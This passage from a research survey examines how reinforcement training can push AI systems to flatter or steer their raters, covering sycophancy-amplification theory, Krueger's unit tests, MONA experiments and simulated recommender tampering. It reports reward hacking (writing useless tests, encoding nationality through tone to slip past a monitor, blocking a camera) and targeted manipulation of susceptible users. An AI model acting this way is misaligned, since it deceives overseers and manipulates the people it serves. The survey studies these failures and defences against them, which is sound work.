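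Training does find the bad policies in a very small world. Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a grid of twelve squares, with the father one step west of the agent, the mother two steps east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They trained agents by *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated every set-up 1,000 times. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Its reward function included half the banker's reward as long as it stayed uncertain, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1 by the standard its mother would have given it. A second agent, whose reward depended on what the mother would have said if asked, fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

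That agent had only 36 states, counting both its position and its belief about its goal. A language model talking to five people has vastly more options, and training samples only a tiny fraction of them, starting from the model's existing habits. The model may therefore miss a higher-reward way of steering that a perfect optimizer would use. It may also influence people when the scoring rule gives it no incentive to, because nothing in training discouraged the habit. Theorem 1 guarantees an influence incentive only once the horizon is "sufficiently large". Whether the 10 steps used in some runs with language models and simulated users are enough depends on how much reward those users can give once they have changed.

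## Formal models of optimization strength and of knowing the rater

Training usually leaves a model somewhere between its starting behaviour and the policy that would earn the most reward. Developers often keep it there deliberately, by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

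Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is a reply, $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. KL divergence measures how far the new reply probabilities are from the starting model's, and is zero when they are identical. The optimization strength is $\beta$, and the penalty matters less as $\beta$ grows.

### The tilted policy

This problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero for each reply gives

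$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training "tilts" the starting model towards high-reward replies. With two kinds of reply, the odds of the first kind are its starting odds times $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is its reward advantage over the second.

Suppose the starting model flatters in 20% of its replies, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 4. Suppose also that flattery scores 0.5 more than candour. At strength 1, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}\approx 1.65$ and flattery reaches 29%. At strength 4, the factor is $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ and flattery reaches 65%. If flattery and candour score the same, flattery stays at 20% at any strength.

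Strength matters most for strategies the starting model hardly ever uses. A strategy that appears in one in a million replies reaches a 50% probability only when $\beta\Delta$ is about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. That takes a strength $\beta$ of about 28 if the advantage $\Delta$ is 0.5, but less than 3 if the advantage is 5. Real training may need more strength, because it only reinforces replies that it samples.

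The formula applies whatever the source of the reward. If the panel gives live ratings, $\Delta$ includes any leniency that a remark produces before the panellists score it. The previous section's condition for softening to win was that the advantage $\Delta$ be positive.

Papers define $\beta$ differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) use it for strength, as here. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) multiply the penalty by $\beta$. The tilt is then $e^{r/\beta}$, so a strength of 4 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.25.

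KL divergence has been a common measure of optimization strength since Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained models against an imperfect copy of a fixed "gold" reward model and found that the gold score rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect score does not have to produce this curve, since a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks replies correctly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add that how far it is worth moving a model from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In the simplest case, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that distance.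 A panel that takes weeks to produce one verdict would therefore provide too few comparisons to support much optimization. All this work on over-optimization holds the true judgment fixed, so it covers mistakes in copying the raters but not changes in the raters themselves.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues use the tilted policy to ask when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Divide the replies to a request into those that agree and those that correct. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be their shares under the starting model, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ within each group. The change in the rate of agreement is

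$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

The result follows because training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a larger average weight than correcting ones. Because of the factor $p_1p_0$, a starting model that almost never or almost always agrees with false beliefs has little room to change.

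When optimization is weak, $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$ if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. As optimization gets stronger, the comparison depends more on the few best-scoring replies, and the direction can reverse. Suppose that every candid reply scores 1, that 95% of flattering replies score 0, and that the other 5% are skilful enough to score 3. Flattering replies then average only 0.15. If 20% of replies are flattering before training, that share falls to 15% at strength 1 but rises to 42% at strength 2 and 97% at strength 4. These illustrative numbers are adapted from a counterexample in the paper, which has the rare high scores among the correcting replies. A developer who tested this model after only light training would conclude that training was reducing flattery.

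### What the raters must prefer

Reward models usually assume that people's choices follow the *Bradley–Terry* rule, under which a rater prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$. A reward advantage of 0.5 corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. So in the example above, if raters preferred flattery only 62% of the time, flattery would rise from 20% to 65% at strength 4, and to 97% at strength 10.

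The condition that Shapira and colleagues derive concerns *mixed pairs*, in which one reply $y_1$ agrees with the false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. Write $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ for the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. Under weak optimization, training amplifies agreement if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{P(y_0\succ y_1)}\right]>0$$

where the average runs over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model. The reason is that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted difference in reward for each pair equals the logarithm of the odds of winning. Averaging over mixed pairs then gives the difference in average reward between the two groups.

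Weak optimization can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are grossly servile, win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimization reduces it. The condition also assumes that a single scale of rewards can reproduce the raters' choices. When it cannot, the bias has to be large compared with the error in the fit. The paper gives a four-reply example in which a positive bias produces a negative reward gap.

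Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the false belief expressed in the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies, but they do not test this. The conjecture applies directly to the panel, whose members would judge an AI's responses to their own views about pigs.

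### How often the condition holds

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an unjustified challenge. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The two sets of replies were generated with different system instructions, so part of the gap may reflect higher scores for an encouraging style rather than for agreement.

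They then varied the optimization strength with *best-of-N* selection, which draws $N$ replies from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, the selected replies agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Stronger optimization can therefore reduce steering where the reward is sound. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

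Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from human raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to measure how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were in three large sets of human comparisons. The preferred reply was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this came from cases where the user was right. But on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the kind nearest to the panel's subject, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own requests. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture about people judging replies to their own requests, but the datasets differ in too many ways to confirm it.

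The same paper has some evidence on optimization strength. The researchers trained a small language model with an automated judge under pairs of grading rubrics. They chose values that tend to reward agreement, such as supportiveness, and in each pair one rubric emphasized the value and the other its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the paired models grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The effect is modest but in the direction the formula predicts.

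Reward may not fully explain sycophancy either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, models defer to the source more often than to the user. On this account, models agree with mistaken users partly because they give too much weight to whatever appears in the conversation. In the formula, that would raise the starting rate $p_1$ without any influence from raters.

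### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

$$\lambda^{*}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

They prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary trained policy among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model does. In the first flattery example, the penalty is 0.5 at any strength, which exactly cancels the advantage. In the example with rare, high-scoring flattery, the penalty is zero at strength 1 and about 0.53 at strength 2, so a penalty tuned on a lightly trained model would fail on a heavily trained one.

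The result is theoretical, and the penalty does not remove flattery already present in the starting model. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and a list of false beliefs. That may be feasible for factual questions, but not for the panel, because its members met to discuss whether their beliefs about pigs are wrong.

### Flattering everyone or only some

So far, every rater has faced the same policy. Now suppose that a share $p$ of raters is gameable, and that flattery earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while candour earns 0 from both. These rewards are invented for illustration. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart has to treat them alike, so flattery earns it an average of

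$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

Flattering every rater beats candour only if more than half of the raters are gameable. A model that recognizes the gameable raters can flatter only them and earn $p$, their share of all raters, which beats candour whenever $p$ is above zero. If 2% of raters are gameable, flattering everyone earns −0.96 and flattering only the gameable raters earns +0.02.

Putting these rewards into the tilted policy, again starting from 20% flattery and using strength 4, gives the following rates.

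| Share of gameable raters | Flattery by a model that cannot tell | Flattery of gameable raters by a model that can | Flattery of other raters by a model that can | Overall flattery by a model that can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 93% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 10% | 93% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 60% | 36% | 93% | 0.5% | 56% |

In the first row, training cuts the overall rate of flattery from 20% to 2.3%, even for the model that targets gameable raters. Someone checking a random sample of that model's conversations would see a large improvement, although it flatters nearly every gameable rater. In the last row, the 40% of raters who dislike flattery are better off with the model that can tell raters apart, because the model that cannot flatters them more than a third of the time.

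The arithmetic leaves out a great deal, most importantly the difficulty of recognizing which raters are gameable. Suppose a clue, such as a certain way of writing, appears in 90% of gameable raters and 10% of the others. If 2% of raters are gameable, only about 16% of those who show the clue are, so flattering everyone who shows it lowers the average reward. At 2%, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable raters as among the others for targeting to raise the average reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports targeting when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, so language models can evidently find strong enough clues in some settings.

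The illustration also assumes that each rater's type is fixed, but an AI might gradually turn a sceptic into a gameable rater. It treats raters one at a time, too. Five panellists in the same room hear the same remarks, so the AI cannot easily flatter one without the other four noticing. Private sessions before the joint deliberation would remove that protection.

### Raters the learner cannot tell apart

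The model that cannot tell who the rater is maximized an average of rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that reward models fitted to comparisons combine people's preferences differently. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they were following.

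Their theorem says that a Bradley–Terry reward model with hidden context ranks replies by *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to the alternatives:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\succ b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible replies. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a closely related version. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, and the predicted rate always increases with the reply's score, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by win rate.

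Borda count does not reflect how strongly people feel. With only flattery and candour to choose from, the reward model favours flattery whenever more than half of the raters do. If the other raters disliked flattery enough to score it −10, it would have the higher average reward only when more than 91% of raters were gameable, but comparisons would still favour it above 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour replies that leave the grants out, although the minority who need them lose far more than the majority gains. Fitting numerical scores by ordinary regression would recover the average reward instead. This complicates the previous section's suggestion that panellists compare replies rather than score them, because comparisons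 cancel a general rise in generosity but also discard the strength of an objection.

With three replies, the same rule can shift the threshold so that a majority's first choice no longer ranks first. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a candid reply to a hedged one and a hedged one to a flattering one, while 45% put hedged first, flattering second and candid last. The candid reply wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. The hedged reply wins 45% against the candid one and 100% against the flattering one, an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore ranks the hedged reply first, and strong optimization gives it to everyone, even though most raters prefer the candid one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes such a reward model as representing a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices, and shows that optimizing for this user can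 leave real users far less satisfied on average than they could have been.

Hidden context also limits targeting. If a frozen reward model receives no information about the person, flattering a gameable rater earns the same score as flattering a sceptic. The chatbot then gains nothing by treating them differently, even if it can identify them exactly. Targeting needs a score that depends on the person, such as a live rating or one from a reward model that responds to clues in the conversation. Such clues do seem to be informative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters preferred agreeable replies more strongly in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% with these users and 14% with the most open ones. Placing a profile of the (synthetic) user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by a further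 7 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. These results show that information about a person changes how readily the models agree, but not that the models had learned who rewards flattery.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each reply, reflecting how much raters might differ, and a training process that maximizes a score near the bottom of that range. In a test with two conflicting sets of rating instructions, this cut the share of harmful replies that the reward model scored above safe ones from 25% to 13%. In the flattery example, this method would favour candour even if 90% of raters were gameable, because the other 10% score flattery at −1. But it would also penalize a sound moral argument that 10% of raters detested.

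## Experiments in small artificial environments

Whether training leads a model to influence its raters depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Researchers can study this in small artificial environments by building in one known way to make later rewards easier to get and observing which algorithms learn to use it. Krueger and colleagues deliberately made their environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed. If a learner doesn't pursue the built-in incentive, the algorithm has probably not revealed it. They call two of these environments *unit tests*, a programming term for small checks on single pieces of code.

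### Two unit tests

The first test is a prediction task. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers, each of which is zero on average, and training penalizes the squared error. The best honest guess is 0 for both. But whenever the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step, and therefore easy to predict. If the first number normally has variance $\sigma^2$ and the second has variance 1, the expected error per step is

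$$\underbrace{\sigma^2 + 1}_{\text{always predict 0}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{0 + (1 + 0.5^2) = 1.25}_{\text{predict just over 0.5 for the second number}}$$

The second policy wins whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. It gives a worse answer now to make the next question easier.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

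| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. However, a learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should defect. The researchers want it to defect because they are testing whether an algorithm meant to be short-sighted actually is, so a learner that mostly cooperates fails. Cooperation represents any action that gives up some reward now for a higher score later, such as spending an hour winning over a panellist who will be back next month.

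### What an outer loop changes

Krueger and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the prediction task. For the prisoner's dilemma, they used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more probable, and gave future rewards a weight of zero. These ordinary learners passed, almost never investing in later steps.

The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as its learning rate. The reward and the inner algorithm stayed the same, and the outer loop compared learners only by their results on the last step of each interval. With large populations, learners now often failed both tests. Failures became more common as the population grew from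 10 to 100 to 1,000 and as the intervals got shorter. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that favors future reward, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Learners also failed when the interval was a single step, so that neither loop optimised for anything beyond the current reward. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the outer loop having a longer horizon than the inner one. The likely explanation is that a learner's current behaviour correlates with its past behaviour, so selecting on current reward favours learners that cooperated earlier. A learner that switches from cooperation to defection scores 0.5 once, and then −0.5 at every step after that. Its cooperating rivals go on scoring 0, so the outer loop tends to overwrite it.

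Two control experiments distinguished between these explanations. In one, the outer loop maximized the total reward over each interval, and learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The other used Q-learning, with no outer loop and again no weight on future rewards. If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperation can look at least as good.

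Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs, it kept cooperating most of the time, and its estimates for the two actions both stayed around −0.07. Running the experiment for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000 did not fix this. The researchers had given each learner one invented memory of a defection that scored −0.5 and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect.

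The unit tests are the clearest evidence that returning evaluators matter, because giving up reward now can lead to more later only if the environment carries over the effects of the last step. They also show that scoring each session separately may not prevent steering if a company then keeps whichever version of its model scores best. The risk depends on the amount of selection. Population-based training made up to 1,000 comparisons at a time and could repeat them after every step. A company that compares five versions once a month applies far less selection, and in the tests small populations and long intervals between comparisons produced few failures.

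### Rotating learners and rotating raters

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues use *context swapping*. They run one copy of the environment per learner and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the score of the rival that arrives next instead of its own. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to an environment before the outer loop compares scores.

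This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both unit tests, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a more complicated environment, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender puts one article at the top of the page and tries to predict what the user will click. Showing a user an article always increases that user type's interest in the topic. Users interested in the top article become more likely to return, and over time the least interested types leave. A recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by learning what people like, changing what they like or changing who visits.

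Population-based training, with 20 learners and comparisons every ten steps, made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and further. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Recommenders trained without it also changed their users, because the environment guarantees some change, so the evidence for an added incentive is the extra change under population-based training. That extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. Less accurate recommenders changed their users less with population-based training than without it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the opportunity to influence users. The results also required a roughly even mix of users at the start and a user base that changed faster than individual interests.

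Adding context swapping to population-based training made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. Without population-based training, context swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverged. Once one copy has mostly sports fans and another mostly political readers, the best recommendations differ, and a learner that keeps moving between them has trouble learning what to recommend in either.

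The equivalent for human raters would be to rotate panellists between competing versions of the AI, so that no version is marked by the people it has made more lenient. This may help against an outer loop, but it may also make the marks noisier, because human panellists differ from the start, much as the simulated audiences came to differ. Panellists also need to have followed an argument to judge it, so developers could rotate them between deliberations but not easily during one.

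The third, more basic difficulty is that context swapping relies on the learners being separate and competing. If one model talks to all the panellists, a panellist it has made more lenient in one conversation gives the same model a higher mark in the next, so rotation does not remove the correlation that misled Q-learning. Using panellists who have never talked to the model would avoid this, but every deliberation would need new ones.

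### One step at a time, with a far-sighted overseer

Rotation tries to stop a learner from collecting later rewards for its earlier actions. A more direct approach is to give actions no credit for later rewards. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this while still training the AI for long tasks.

Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake. *Multi-step* reward hacking needs at least two steps that achieve nothing separately, as when an AI lowers a panel's standards on Monday and presents a weak argument on Friday. A new step begins whenever the AI receives a reward or a response it could react to, so a conversation with a panel contains many steps even if the developers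 score it only once.

For an action $a$ in situation $s$, MONA replaces the reward expected later with an overseer's opinion:

$$\underbrace{r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\text{later rewards}]}_{\text{ordinary reinforcement learning}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)}_{\text{MONA}}$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgment before seeing the action's results. The AI can still learn to take preparatory steps, but only when the overseer can see how they would help.

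Theorem 3.1 states what this does to the AI's incentives. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An AI has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximize. Let $s_i$ be the situation that action $a_i$ directly affects, and let $T$ be the last step. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI has an incentive to control every situation $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and every reward $r_i, \dots, r_T$, because the path

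$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

reaches them all. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. Its action still affects later situations, but no path leads from them to anything it is maximizing at that step.

MONA removes the AI's incentive to influence a panellist's mood next week, because that mood belongs to a later situation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained with MONA still has reason to manipulate whoever supplies the approval $r^A_i$, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They state that the method cannot solve sycophancy within a single reply. The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour over several steps, because an AI might stumble on a multi-step hack whose first step happens to be rewarded anyway, or pursue one because of habits it acquired elsewhere.

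### Three experiments with MONA

Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In each comparison, the two methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program, and it earned reward based on how many of the tests the program passed. Another model checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way had learned to write tests that were correct but useless. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and a program that returned whatever list it received. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list.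 Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the reward it was optimizing, while MONA did better on a separate set of good tests.

This experiment most resembles the panel, because the model's first action helps set the standard for its second. One feature was artificial, in that the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Otherwise it would have been too good at the problems to improve. They suspect the instruction affected what the model explored.

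**Judging loans.** A language model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only its summary. The researchers invented the data so that the right decision is always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. Deciding by whether income exceeds expenses is right only 70% of the time. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

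The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the one trained in the ordinary way scored higher. Penalties from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinarily trained model had found a way to convey nationality through tone, without naming it. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably in its summary of her application, although she earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary emphasised how little she had left over. Changing applicants' nationalities in this way greatly reduced that model's reward and made no difference to the reward of the model trained with MONA.

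The monitor seems to have had little to do with the model's use of tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. The worry for a panel is that the model could change a decision just by describing the same income and expenses more warmly or coldly. Human raters face a similar problem with framing.

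**Blocking a camera.** On a grid of 16 squares, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original experiment's released data:

| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
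|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. Longer horizons made blocking more common. But when the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe, because the trick then took more steps than training gave credit for.

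The "perfect overseer" here was a computed score for how well each move served the intended goal. Heath replaced it with a pair of simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent still never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything may have had no chance to cheat. The runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most were single runs. They don't show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer once the agent becomes competent.

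In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues describe a fourth environment, in which the expected hack did not last. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training they tried this, sometimes signalling through their opening bids, but then went back to competing. The researchers attribute this to difficulties with the learning set-up. The other three environments are the ones where ordinary training did find the hack. They show that it can happen and that removing credit for later rewards can prevent it, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

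### When approval depends on what happened

A natural way to improve the overseer's approval is to base it on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which decided whether to grant the loan, and using the correctness of that decision as the approval for the summary. The hack returned even though training still optimized one step at a time. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to the tone without having been trained to read such signals.

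The same thing happened early in the ordinary training, when the model used a tone that an untrained reader would also respond to. Its two steps later developed a better-coordinated code, which a frozen reader could not use as well. Influence that works on an unsuspecting reader was easier to find than influence that depends on a partner.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. A slightly looser method is to predict whether the action will help the AI finish it. The overseer could also ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but the traders might notice a hidden signal, correctly expect it to earn reward, and bid up the approval without telling anyone why. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier, and waiting for the real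 outcome amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A panel's verdict after deliberation is a real outcome that reflects how the sessions went, including their effects on the panellists. Using it as the approval for the AI's first remark would therefore undo the protection, even if the developers call their method myopic. Using a reward model that predicts the final verdict from a single remark might also undo it.

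To keep the protection, somebody would have to judge each remark before its effects are known. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to spend as long as an entire research project on one approval, so a separate group could read the transcript up to a certain remark and deliberate for a week about whether it was a good next move. But the developers would lose what they wanted from the panel, a judgment by people who had thought the whole question through with the AI's help. If a consideration's importance became clear only three sessions after the AI raised it, the AI would receive little approval for raising it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss, comparing it to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a blunder.

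A flattering remark can still sway a group that only reads it. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are often easier to spot, and they advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it seems stronger for a computer program, where someone can examine a suspicious line, than for the wording of a claim about how pigs suffer.

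MONA also leaves out the outer loop, in which developers choose between versions of a system by their final verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA in combination with this selection, but the unit tests suggest that the selection could matter if developers compared enough versions.

### Simulated recommenders

Research on recommender systems has tested short and long horizons on simulated people whose preferences shift. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that their feed serves well. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly than others, which makes them easier to please, so a recommender can gain by moving users towards those preferences.

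The researchers trained recommenders to maximize either immediate engagement or engagement over the whole interaction. They then scored the same recommendations against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Scored by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
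|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

In the first two columns, the long-horizon recommender got about 30% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users would have got nothing out of the recommendations with their earlier preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

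The last two columns add the second and third standards to the reward, so recommenders are penalized for moving people away from those standards. With this penalty, recommenders trained with the long horizon protected users' earlier preferences better than those trained with the short one. Looking ahead helps an AI avoid changing people if the reward penalizes the change. But the penalty requires an estimate of how people would have developed without the system, and for a panel that means estimating what its members would have concluded on their own. Carroll and colleagues could learn such estimates from 7,500 simulated interaction histories. They say they chose a setting where long-horizon training would produce recommenders that manipulate users, so the size of the gap is specific to their simulation.

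In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users. It showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earned reward for clicks. Based on studies of social media, the researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users like their own side's articles more. The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the articles to learn each user's political leaning. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarize centrists, so it showed them centrist articles.

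The recommender inferred who was who from users' clicks, without being told, and adapted its behaviour accordingly. This is a simple form of targeting, and the strategy also worked on users who were not in its training. A model in a long conversation with a panellist has much more information to use than a few clicks.

The polarizing strategy also had little advantage. A simple alternative, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most-clicked source, got about as much reward. Yet the recommender learned the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it. They had chosen a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually, so that even a small advantage would show. Training a large neural network offers no such guarantee and might well have produced the harmless alternative.

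All these simulated users react to the system by a fixed rule and never become suspicious of it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) analyses what happens if users can change their behaviour in response to the system. A user who always clicks drifts away from their original opinion, as in earlier models, but one who gradually uses the system less drifts back. Panellists who notice that they are being steered might likewise discount what the AI tells them. However, they can't cut back on sessions as freely as someone can close an app, and they may not notice flattery or careful framing.

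## Language models trained on simulated users and automated judges

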